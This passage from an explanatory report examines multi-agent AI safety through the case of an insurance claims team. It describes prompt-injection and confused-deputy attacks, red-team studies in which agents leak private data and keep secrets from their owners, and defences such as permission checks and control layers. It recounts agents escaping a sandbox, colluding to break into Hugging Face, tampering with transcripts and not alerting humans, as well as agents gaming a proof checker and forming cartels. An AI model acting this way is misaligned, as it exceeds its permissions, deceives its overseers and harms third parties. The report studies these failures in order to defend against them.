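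Reid and colleagues also suggest shortening or summarising the history that agents see, because conformity tends to build up over many rounds. Doing so could make constraint drift worse, so a team that summarises its discussions should pass on the rules and the original documents unchanged.

For shared files, the insurer can record who created each one and from what source. A label saying that Sonnet had created the mailing list with no source might have ended the search on the first day. It would have worked only if the agents, or someone supervising them, had read the label and given it more weight than the file's name. Recorded origins also help with repair, because staff can find every note that relied on a false entry. (Content that an attacker plants in a shared file is a different problem, which calls for limits on what agents obey.)

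Checks against outside facts are the best protection against drift. Each week, the insurer's staff could compare a sample of claims marked "urgent" with the written definition and with what the policyholders reported. A program could compare the payments in the claims file with the bank's records. If either check finds an error, staff have to correct the file and the agents' memories as well as the claim. Reid and colleagues don't consider any of the measures they discuss for the AI Village case a clean fix, and no experiment has yet compared these remedies on long tasks.

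### Judges that share the team's mistakes

An LLM judge is in effect another voter. Suppose the assessment agent and the judge would each be wrong on 10 percent of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1 percent of claims. If a misleading clause leads both to err on 5 percent of claims, as in the voting example, the judge lets through wrong decisions on about 5.3 percent of claims, which is more than half of the agent's errors.

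Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they counted shared mistakes as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had missed. An insurer that uses such a judge to compare two assessment agents could therefore choose the worse one.

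A judge that works from the documents may do better than one that relies on its own knowledge, but not if the documents mislead both models. How the team uses the judge matters too. In the system Patel and colleagues describe, a language model picks the best answer, but only from the group that won the vote, so it can't choose a correct answer that lost.

Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend measuring the errors of each combination of judge and model against known answers. The insurer could take several hundred closed claims that experienced adjusters have reviewed and count how many of the team's wrong decisions the judge approves. High agreement between the judge and the team wouldn't show that the judge catches errors, because two models with the same blind spot can agree on a wrong answer.

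## Limiting what agents may do and whom they obey

If an agent obeys a false message rather than only believing it, the result may be a wrongful payment instead of a bad report. At the insurer, any agent that can write to the claims file or message another agent can write the word "approved". The payment agent can't tell from that word whether someone with the right to approve the claim has done so. Even a digital signature would prove only which agent sent the message, not that this agent was entitled to ask for a payment.

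### The confused deputy

Suppose the payment agent is instructed to pay claims that the assessment agent has approved. The triage agent, which has no access to the bank account, reads an invoice for 4,000 dollars and writes to the payment agent, "Claim 3127 is approved, please pay the repair firm today." The triage agent may have misread a note in the file, or someone may have planted text in the invoice to prompt this message. The request has the same form as one from the assessment agent, and the payment agent calls the bank's payment service with its own credentials. The bank checks the credentials, finds that the payment agent may send up to 5,000 dollars without a signature, and transfers the money.

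The triage agent has in effect spent 4,000 dollars without permission, even though no access rule failed. It never touched the account, the payment agent stayed below its spending limit, and the bank served an authorised user. Security engineers would call the payment agent a confused deputy here, because it holds a power on behalf of one party and uses it for another.

The pattern also occurs outside AI, but Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. They also describe a variant in which an agent without the necessary permission starts a sub-agent that has it and delegates the task. Telling the payment agent to ask for confirmation wouldn't help much, because the triage agent would confirm the request.

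### Injected text that moves between agents

In a prompt injection, an agent follows text that it should have treated as data. In a team, one agent may read the planted text and another may act on it. Yang and colleagues trace a case in which agents relay outside content in good faith until it reaches one that can run code or send email. Each step can look valid because the input was allowed, the task seemed reasonable and the request came from a legitimate agent on the team. Only tracing the request back to its origin reveals the violation. Planted text can also stay in shared memory and influence agents after staff have removed the original document.

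*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such text can get in Magentic-One, a general-purpose team whose orchestrator reads every agent's reply before choosing the next step. In the tests, an attacker controlled everything that one agent, the file reader, sent back. The researchers paired 14 attacker goals with 14 office and programming tasks wherever the team had the necessary tools, and ran each of the resulting 164 combinations five times.

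The attacker succeeded in 65 percent of the 820 trials with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 52 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra and 50 percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With Sol, the team deleted part of a database in every trial that had this goal, and in 83 percent of the relevant trials it ran a script that sent its files to an outside address. The file reader only had to supply text, which other agents then acted on. Sol also completed the most tasks when nobody interfered, so using a more capable model did not protect the team here. However, an attacker who controls all of an agent's replies would probably succeed more often than one who has planted text in a single invoice.

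### Two weeks of requests from strangers

Agents also have trouble telling which people they should obey. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents. The six named agents ran on OpenClaw with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account and access to a chat server. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

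The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, unless the request was obviously suspicious. One researcher, claiming to be short of time, asked an agent for a list of recent emails. It gave him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, in which the researchers had planted a social security number, bank details and medical information. The agent refused a direct request for the social security number, but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the whole email. It seems to have responded to how harmful the request sounded, although who was asking mattered more.

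In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to keep a secret from its owner and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after asking the researcher twice, it reset its entire mail setup. This cut off its access to the account, and the owner had to reinstall the software. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

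Shapira and colleagues also report impersonation of an owner, runaway use of computing resources, unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another, and the partial takeover of a system. Some attempts failed. For example, an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email.

These cases show that capable models with realistic tools can fail in these ways. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that agents reliably recognise whose instructions to follow. The study can't show how often agents fail, and Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate this. The participants were looking for weaknesses, the paper presents eleven cases chosen as representative, and the software was at an early stage and often malfunctioned. Above all, the agents worked with almost no restrictions, so the study gives no evidence on which controls would have prevented these failures.

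### Permissions, identities and fresh checks

Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each delegation. An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part needs, and none that it lacks itself.

Suppose the insurer's orchestrator may read all policies, write to the claims file and order payments. It could give the assessment agent the right to read one policy and write one assessment, for one hour. If the assessment agent starts a sub-agent to compare repair prices, the sub-agent can't receive the right to order payments, because the assessment agent doesn't have it. This also prevents an agent from starting a helper with more rights than it has itself.

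Narrowing access helps less with the payment agent, because its job requires access to the bank. Its permission therefore has to depend on the claim. It could receive the right to make a single payment of 4,000 dollars to one repair firm for claim 3127, instead of a general right to pay up to 5,000 dollars. The assessment would create this right, and the triage agent would be unable to create it.

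Authority can also change while a task is running, so Reid and colleagues want it checked again at every privileged action. When the payment agent orders a transfer, a program checks whether the assessment agent approved this claim, whether the payee and amount match the approval, and whether anyone has withdrawn it. The triage agent's message may still prompt the payment agent to order the transfer, but the transfer would fail the check. If staff suspend a repair firm at noon because of forged invoices, the afternoon's payments would still go through if permission were checked only at nine. In long tasks, withdrawing a permission must also interrupt agents that are already at work, including any sub-agents still running after the agent that started them has stopped.

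The program can apply these rules only if it can identify which agent is making the request. Each running agent therefore needs its own identity, even if several use the same model and instructions. If the insurer's three agents shared one account, the bank couldn't tell which of them had ordered a payment. An agent shouldn't use an employee's login either, because it could then do everything the employee can.

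These controls can't detect a bad decision by an agent that has the authority to make it. If planted text causes the assessment agent to accept a forged invoice, the agent issues a valid approval and the payment passes every check. Narrow permissions limit the loss to one claim, but the insurer still needs to check the assessment itself. Narrow permissions also create work, because someone has to define them and step in when an agent lacks one it needs. If the insurer sets them too tightly, its staff may start granting every request without reading it.

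### A check between the decision and its effect

The insurer could write its payment rules into the payment agent's instructions or into a separate program that checks each payment order before the bank receives it. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, compared these approaches in simulated price negotiations. Before an agent's proposal is executed, their control layer checks it against the agent's role, the seller's limits and the platform's rules. The layer then approves, revises, blocks or escalates the proposal and records the decision.

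The test used a selling agent and 50 invented buyers who all behaved badly. Some claimed to be poor to push the price down, some tried to obtain bank details, and others planted instructions, refused to say what they wanted or wasted time. The seller could not go below $90, and the buyer could not go above $120. Each negotiation lasted at most ten rounds.

Without the layer, a seller running on GPT-5.4 reached a deal in 94 percent of negotiations but broke at least one rule in 88 percent, committing 205 violations in total. Only 12 percent of negotiations ended in a deal with no violation. With the layer, no violation took effect and 96 percent ended in a valid deal.

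A separate comparison tested which parts of the layer were responsible.

| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Negotiations with a valid deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 98% | 2% |
| Code that checks only the price | 42% | 50% |
| All checks, which only block | 0% | 60% |
| All checks, with automatic repair | 0% | 94% |

Putting the rules in the instructions had no effect on violations. Enforcing the rules in code prevented them, but when the code only blocked bad proposals, four in ten negotiations ended without a deal. When the program instead corrected a bad proposal, for example by changing an offer of 85 dollars to 90, the negotiation could continue. The insurer could similarly reduce a payment order of 4,400 dollars to the 4,000 that the assessment agent approved. It could not correct a mismatched bank account this way, because no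 rule can determine which account is right, so an employee would have to investigate.

The layer also changed the seller's average reward (profit above the minimum price, less a small penalty for each round), which fell from 26.95 to 18.39 with GPT-5.4 but rose from 19.72 to 21.67 with Qwen-3.5. The formula counts a sale below the minimum as zero profit rather than a loss, so it overstates the earnings of a seller that makes such sales.

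The absence of violations is less impressive than it looks, because the program presumably blocked the same kinds of action that the researchers counted as violations. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that more indirect wording might evade the checks. Zero violations in 50 negotiations is also compatible with a true rate of almost 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. A buyer who discovered the repair rule could keep offering less than 90 dollars, knowing that the program would settle at 90, but the researchers did not test this.

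The layer governed one selling agent, so the experiment doesn't test a team. Its result should apply to teams best for actions like payments, because the insurer can put the check at the bank account and cover every agent's requests. It should apply less well to assessments, because there may be no fixed limit to compare a proposal with.

### Protecting the plan and the messages

Checking actions individually can miss an attack on the plan. When a step fails, many orchestrators read the explanation from the agent responsible for it and rewrite the rest of the plan. A malicious agent can use this explanation to propose its own steps or get a fraud check removed.

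Kaer, Mallick and colleagues' system, prevents the planner from reading that explanation. An agent that fails has to choose its reason from a fixed list, which includes "access denied" and "information not found", and the planner sees only that reason. The planner may then change the unfinished part of the plan in seven ways, such as rerunning a step, giving it to another agent or inserting a new step. Before the new plan takes effect, the orchestrator confirms that each agent will use only tools the user allowed for the task, and that each result will go only to agents allowed to receive it. A gateway also blocks any tool call outside the current step's permissions.

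ControlValve, an earlier defence, restricts the flow of messages. Before the task starts, it works out from the user's request which agents may call which others and in what order, and writes rules for the instructions each may receive. It then blocks any call that breaks these restrictions.

Mallick and colleagues tested both defences with the same attacks they used on Magentic-One. They also did 70 more runs per model without an attacker to measure how much work the agents completed, and tested a version of Kaer in which agents reported failures in their own words.

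| System | Sol: attacks blocked | Sol: tasks completed | Terra: attacks blocked | Terra: tasks completed | DeepSeek: attacks blocked | DeepSeek: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, no defence | 35.0% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 78.6% | 50.1% | 84.3% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 34.3% | 78.7% | 54.3% |
| Kaer with free-text reports | 75.7% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 60.0% | 72.3% | 51.4% |
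| Kaer | 92.3% | 64.3% | 88.0% | 65.7% | 79.9% | 41.4% |

Teams completed far fewer tasks with either defence. With Sol, the completion rate was 27 percentage points lower with Kaer than with no defence, and 37 points lower with ControlValve. With DeepSeek, the team using Kaer completed only half as many tasks as the undefended team, and Kaer blocked hardly any more attacks than ControlValve.

Kaer completes fewer tasks largely because its agents must choose their reports from a fixed list. In one task, the team had to report a company's quarterly revenue, which appeared only on a web page for investors. An agent can report that it didn't find the information, but it can't tell the planner where to look. Free-text reports can include such details. With Sol, they raised completion to 74 percent but let about three times as many attacks succeed. ControlValve completed fewer tasks because it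 fixed its rules before the task began and then rejected steps that became necessary later.

Mallick and colleagues deliberately designed all the tasks so that the plan had to change along the way, which is the situation in which ControlValve should do worst. Ordinary claims follow the same route each time, so they would probably lose less work under either defence. There were only 14 tasks, repeated five times, so a few tasks account for much of the difference in completion. The percentage of attacks blocked also doesn't show whether the team finished the user's task while under attack.

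In most of the attacks that still succeeded against Kaer, the malicious agent reported success and hid instructions in its output, which the next agent followed. The researchers then had a language model check every result before passing it on. When the malicious agent always claimed success, this check raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87 to 96.8 percent with both GPT models, without noticeably reducing the amount of work completed. With DeepSeek, it also raised the number of completed runs from 29 to 38 out of 70, because it caught unintentional mistakes.

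An attacker who knows how Kaer works could still choose whichever reason leads to the repair he wants. For instance, he could claim a file is missing so that the planner sends him another agent's results. Mallick and colleagues point out that he would receive only data the policies already allow his agent to have, and that each request uses up part of a fixed repair budget. Their argument is plausible, but these limits would offer much protection only if the insurer set the policies tightly.

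### Keeping one client's data from another

Information can reach the wrong person even if nobody attacks the team. Suppose a burst pipe floods two flats, and the same assessment agent handles both claims in one context. The agent tells one policyholder that her neighbour's claim is delayed because of his hospital stay. She has no right to know this, even if it is accurate and helpful.

Reid and colleagues call this context leakage. They attribute it partly to training, which mostly prepares models for conversations with a single user and doesn't teach them to track who may know what. They cite a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40 percent of tasks that involved summarising a meeting with several parties, despite instructions to protect it. They also cite evidence that models become worse at withholding information as a conversation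 gets longer, so a short test would underestimate the risk for an agent that works through claims all day.

The most direct remedy is to give each client and each task a separate context, so that the agent handling one flat has no information about the other to reveal. Any memory that persists between claims needs the same separation, or the agent could retrieve the neighbour's details from it. The insurer can also give each agent only the information it needs, so that a medical report never reaches the payment agent.

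Some agents need to refer to private data without reading it. Reid and colleagues suggest replacing the data with placeholders. The agent that drafts a payment letter would write "claimant's account", and a trusted program would insert the account number only after confirming that the recipient may see it. A model can also write a short program that processes the data, while other software runs the program and tracks where each piece of information goes. Filters on outgoing letters are a useful last check, but they have trouble recognising a secret the agent has paraphrased.

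Separation may also remove useful information. An agent that sees both claims might notice that the neighbours submitted the same invoice. The insurer could have a program compare invoice numbers across all claims and return only whether there is a match. That would preserve this fraud check, but agents still couldn't notice connections between claims that the program wasn't written to find.

### What a defence has to cover

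Yang and colleagues review 197 works and describe each defence by five properties. The table shows these properties for the program that checks the insurer's payments.

| Property | The payment check |
|---|---|
| The harm and the route it must block | Any request that leads to a payment without approval |
| What it can observe | The payment order and the record of approvals |
| Where and when it can intervene | Before the order reaches the bank |
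| What it trusts | That only the assessment agent or staff can record an approval |
| How it recovers | Staff recall the payment and correct everything based on it |

The fourth row would be a problem for the insurer because all three agents can write to the claims file. If the program looked for approvals there, the triage agent could create one by mistake or because of planted text. Approvals need a separate record that the triage agent can't change.

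The review divides existing defences into four kinds. The first, which includes the checks on payments, controls identity and permissions. The second changes which agents can influence each other or how a group combines their answers. The third looks for suspicious behaviour and isolates the agent responsible, and the fourth tracks where information came from and where it may go. One system can combine several kinds.

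Yang and colleagues find that blocking one route often leaves another open. In the experiments with Sol, for example, ControlValve almost completely stopped attacks that relied on running a planted script, but in 80 percent of the relevant trials the attacker could still get the team to leave out a necessary agent. Kaer stopped that attack every time, but in 34 percent of the relevant trials it failed to detect that the malicious agent had skipped its work. At the insurer, blocking messages from the triage agent to the payment agent would achieve little if both still used the same claims file.

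A defence may also cover too little of the run or act too late. A monitor attached to one agent can check that agent's messages closely but may miss an instruction assembled from several agents' output. A central monitor covers more of the team, often in less detail, and staff have to trust that its logs are complete. If an alarm comes an hour after a payment, staff can only try to get the money back.

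Researchers have given recovery less attention than prevention. Of the 44 works in the review that mainly evaluate security, 42 test an attack or another failure, and only 16 of these also test a defence. Stopping the source of a failure doesn't remove what other agents have copied from it, as with the AI Village's imaginary mailing list. After a false approval, the insurer's staff would also have to withdraw any permissions that approval created and confirm that the payment check works again before the team sends more money.

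## When agents coordinate against their instructions

The insurer's two assessment agents are supposed to judge large claims independently, but they could defeat that safeguard by sharing their figures through the claims file. They could do this without an outside attacker or exceeding their permissions. Unlike agents that make the same error by accident, they would be working together to get around a rule.

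Two cases of agents coordinating against their instructions became public in the summer of 2026. At OpenAI, agents broke into another company's systems. At Google DeepMind, agents cheated on a set of mathematical problems while other agents in the same group tried to stop them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a target program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Under its instructions, an agent would fail if it obtained the data any other way. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut it off from the internet and the other agents.

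The containment failed, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95 percent of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

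Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken in the specified way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used. On 8 July, one agent used this service to ask the others for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting on this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

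The agents had worked out early on how to produce the required data without solving their tasks, and submitting it would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and, judging by the reasoning they wrote out before acting, believed that a second check of their recorded actions would fail them. OpenAI was not using such a check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the check worked.

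One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the job while a few others coordinated them.

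The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, using words such as "hold" and "veto", and these rules sometimes worked. When the agent responsible for a shared file went silent, another announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none replied.

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. The coordinating agent assigned recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. The recruiters sometimes heavily pressured those that hesitated.

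Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found one that refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Otherwise, objections rarely changed what agents did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

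No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

### What OpenAI missed and what it changed

Agents first sent each other messages in the spring. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. By 26 May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue.

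On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected service offline, paused some evaluations, repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted the work on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood that the agents' communication mattered. The agents had a new board the day after the restart. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and began to contain it on 20 July.

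OpenAI has since deactivated the research model and closed it to its own researchers. As part of a wider plan that also covers model training, it is tightening network access, monitoring its models' written reasoning and centralising its incident response. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the company also slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards.

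In their independent investigation, Wijk and colleagues couldn't assess whether these measures would work, because they and OpenAI had agreed to leave safeguards and remedies out of its scope. They also left out the incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the research model themselves. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

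The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Agents running on this model had taken part in the attack, and the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Agents had also tampered with at least 96 transcripts, which showed actions that differed from what the agent had done, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests. The number of participants is therefore more reliable than any account of their motives.

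### How cheating spread through DeepMind's agents

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to observe how a large group of agents would collaborate. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and, according to tbreak, had the same core instructions apart from a randomly assigned mathematical persona.

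The researchers told the agents to work together and gave them a bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library that automatically published every proof the checker accepted. The agents could also report "bugs or grievances" on a private line, which nobody actively monitored (Import AI, 2026). The instructions prohibited cheating and warned that it would earn no credit. But each problem closed permanently once the checker accepted a proof, so an honest agent could lose a problem to a dishonest one.

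In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a problem so that the checker accepted a trivial proof. The library published that agent's fake proofs along with the real ones. Other agents looking for useful techniques found the cheat and copied it, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

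Nine percent of the agents cheated without much hesitation, and another 5 percent refused at first but later cheated. One agent in the second group wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without consequences. Sixty-two percent never noticed and kept working on proofs until no problems were left.

The other 24 percent resisted. One agent checked the library, found that the proofs were fake and told three others. Another confirmed the flaw in a private test, declined to use it, posted a warning, reported the bug and quit. Others organised a boycott, asked the organisers to reopen the problems or proposed better checks. None of this saved the remaining problems, because the resisters couldn't remove a fake proof or penalise the agent that had submitted it, and the researchers read the complaints only after the run.

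The split between cheats and resisters appeared again in independent runs, but these runs don't show how often it would occur with another model, with a stronger checker, or without the rule that closed each problem to everyone else. One agent guessed that the researchers had planted the open problems to test its honesty. If others suspected this without writing it down, the number of resisters may overstate how many would object in ordinary work.

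### What comparisons show about collusion

Neither case shows what the same agents would have done alone. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a study in which Shen and colleagues compared organisations of agents with a single agent using the same model. The organisations often behaved more unethically, which suggests that testing one agent can underestimate the misconduct of a team. But unethical behaviour includes more than collusion, so the study doesn't show how often agents would secretly agree to defeat a safeguard.

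Competing agents have also colluded. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market, Anthropic's Claude formed illegal cartels, lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and to training that made the model resistant to hostile agents. Anderson reports that the behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Training meant to make a model harder to exploit may therefore lead it to collude, and changing the training may prevent this.

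Collusion is profitable in the market because rivals that stop competing can all charge more. The insurer's two assessment agents have no such incentive unless their instructions or training reward agreement. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025) also reports collusion among the group behaviours it observed. The insurer could test its agents by giving them the same claims with and without access to each other's notes. If they approve more bad claims when they can see the notes, their assessments aren't independent.

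### A badly built test or a loss of control

One explanation of the Hugging Face attack is that a badly designed test led similar models to cheat in pursuit of a high score. The tasks were often impossible, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one unusually persistent model. If one copy tends to cheat when it is stuck, hundreds of copies in the same position may appear to be conspiring.

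Training may explain much of the cooperation. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. According to Anderson, the company also thinks that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to others.

The agents' aims also support this explanation. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, a language model classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. When agents tampered with the record of their actions, the reasons they wrote down were about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the attack for Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

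The other explanation is that the incident was an early form of collective loss of control. The best evidence is the authority the group acquired. Agents asked the board for permission, obeyed vetoes, took on work from strangers and treated the behaviour of others as a reason to ignore the limits of their task. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack. A new board also appeared after OpenAI had erased the previous one. One investigator, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it may be the last.

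The sacrifices are harder to interpret. An agent pursuing only a high score had no reason to help others after its run ended. But many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the required data too early, so they expected to lose little by volunteering. At least one agent gave up a very large remaining budget after others persuaded it that its prospects were close to zero.

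It is also unclear how much working as a group added to the agents' abilities. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone, though it never found a general way to fool the scorer. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson cites, coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent ones for the same number of tokens. He expects coordination to be more useful in a real attack, where agents can do many things at once before the defenders respond.

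The 90 percent figure doesn't measure how many agents would join such an attack from an ordinary task. Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used it.

Both explanations can be true, because one is about the cause and the other is about the result. OpenAI couldn't see what the agents were doing in time to correct or stop them, so it did lose control of them for a while, even if a bad test was the cause. The disagreement is about whether the same thing would happen under better conditions. The table lists experiments that could help settle it.

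| Experiment | Expected result if the test and training were to blame | Expected result if groups tend to escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agents only tasks they can complete | Few look for other agents or for ways to cheat | Groups still form and collect powers they don't need |
| Leave out the training in taking orders from other agents | Agents mostly ignore requests from the board | Agents still adopt the group's aims |
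| Mix models from different developers | Coordination weakens | It spreads between models |
| Tell the agents that cheating can't raise their score | They stop | They continue for the sake of the group |

METR has proposed similar questions for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR would ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse, and whether specific training runs had reinforced the misconduct. Answering these questions could take weeks or months, and METR says independent researchers would need deep access to the developer's systems.

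The evidence so far gives some support to both explanations. In the two cases from May that OpenAI describes in most detail, the agents were doing ordinary work: a spreadsheet task and one that needed a protein database. But they too lacked a file they needed, which fits the idea that blocked tasks cause the problem. The problem is not limited to one company. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs. He considers that incident less serious.

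DeepMind's results also show that copies of one model don't always behave alike, since some cheated while others objected. A bad test combined with cooperative training currently seems the better explanation of how the Hugging Face attack began. That explanation is only slightly reassuring for anyone deploying a team, because real work also includes impossible tasks. The insurer's agents will sometimes need a document that no longer exists, and they need a permitted way to report that it is missing and stop.

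### Isolating agents or watching their channels

The obvious remedy is to keep agents apart. If OpenAI's isolation had held, an agent with an impossible task could still have tried to cheat, but it couldn't have recruited hundreds of others or used their discoveries. DeepMind's library likewise let any agent copy another's cheat. Isolation suits the insurer's two assessors especially well because they can work without talking to each other.

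But a team needs some communication, and isolation is hard to maintain. OpenAI's agents found several ways to exchange messages, and a new board appeared within about two days of OpenAI erasing the old one. The Next Web reports that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki to talk to each other. An operator that believes its agents are isolated may also not look for messages between them.

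The DeepMind researchers draw the opposite conclusion. They write that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels", as quoted in The Indian Express. They propose giving agents attractive, structured channels that people can audit and monitor. They also recommend rules that agents help make and penalties that increase with repeated violations. These ideas come from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities govern shared resources.

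Their own experiment partly supports this proposal. Because the library was open, honest agents could inspect the fake proofs and warn others, which shows that some agents will report misconduct if they have somewhere to report it. One agent that began cheating late gave the lack of consequences as a reason, which suggests that penalties could matter. But the cheat spread through the open channels much faster than the agents resisting it could stop it. Because the experiment included no monitoring or penalties, it also doesn't show that behaviour improves when someone responds to reports.

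The evidence also doesn't establish that agents create secret channels because they lack official ones. OpenAI's agents started their board to get help with impossible tasks. An official channel might have met that need, or they might have used it to plan the same attack. Comparing the two cases can't show which would have happened, because the cases differed in too many other ways.

| | OpenAI's agents | DeepMind's agents |
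|---|---|---|
| Channel | Improvised by the agents | Provided by the researchers |
| Participants | Mostly agents already looking for a way to cheat | The whole group |
| Effect of one agent's cheating on others | It could help them | It took problems away from them |
| Way to report misconduct | None that the agents identified | A complaints line that nobody watched |
| Known refusals | One agent refused entirely | 24 percent resisted |

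The third row may explain much of the difference in the last row. DeepMind's honest agents lost something whenever another agent cheated, while OpenAI's agents could benefit from each other's discoveries. Competition for problems may therefore explain the higher number of objections better than the openness of the channel does.

A direct test would give four groups of agents the same model, the same tasks and the same flawed checker. The first group would work in isolation, and the second would have open channels that nobody watched. The third would have open channels, a person or program that answered reports, and penalties for cheating. The fourth would have monitoring but no penalties, so that researchers could tell whether monitoring or penalties had helped. They would compare how many agents cheated, how much honest work they completed and how many tried to set up secret channels.

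Monitoring could also become less effective over time. Anderson warns that if developers train models against a monitor while misconduct still brings high rewards, the models may learn to misbehave more subtly or collude to hide it. He recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from another family, because copies of one model may go wrong together. To penalize an agent, the insurer could withdraw its permissions, cancel the result it obtained by cheating, or remove it from the team.

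OpenAI is combining the two approaches, with stricter confinement and closer monitoring. The insurer can do the same on a smaller scale. Like the voting agents described earlier, the two assessors can decide without seeing each other's decisions or sharing a file. The agents that have to exchange information can use one logged channel, with an alarm that goes off if they communicate any other way. They also need a way to report a problem to a staff member who can suspend the payment while she investigates.

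## Testing the whole team before deployment

Suppose the insurer's assessment agent decides 98 of 100 test claims correctly. Staff picked those claims and made sure that each record was complete. In the team, the triage agent writes the records, the claims file holds notes from earlier weeks, and an approval can lead straight to a payment. The test doesn't show how well the assessment agent handles incomplete records, which it may receive from the triage agent.

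An agent's behaviour also depends on what has happened before. Reid and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that an agent may act quite differently after several rounds of messages than at the start, and that single prompts cannot cover all the possible histories. The insurer therefore has to test the complete team, together with the software, files and controls around it.

### A test procedure

The insurer first has to decide what counts as part of the team. The team includes the three agents, the program that orchestrates them, the claims file, the record of approvals, the payment check and the staff who sign large payments. It may also include other people's agents. If a policyholder lets her own agent fill in the form and answer letters, Reid and colleagues would count that agent as part of the system, although the insurer does not control it. Testers can cover this case by having some test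 agents play policyholders.

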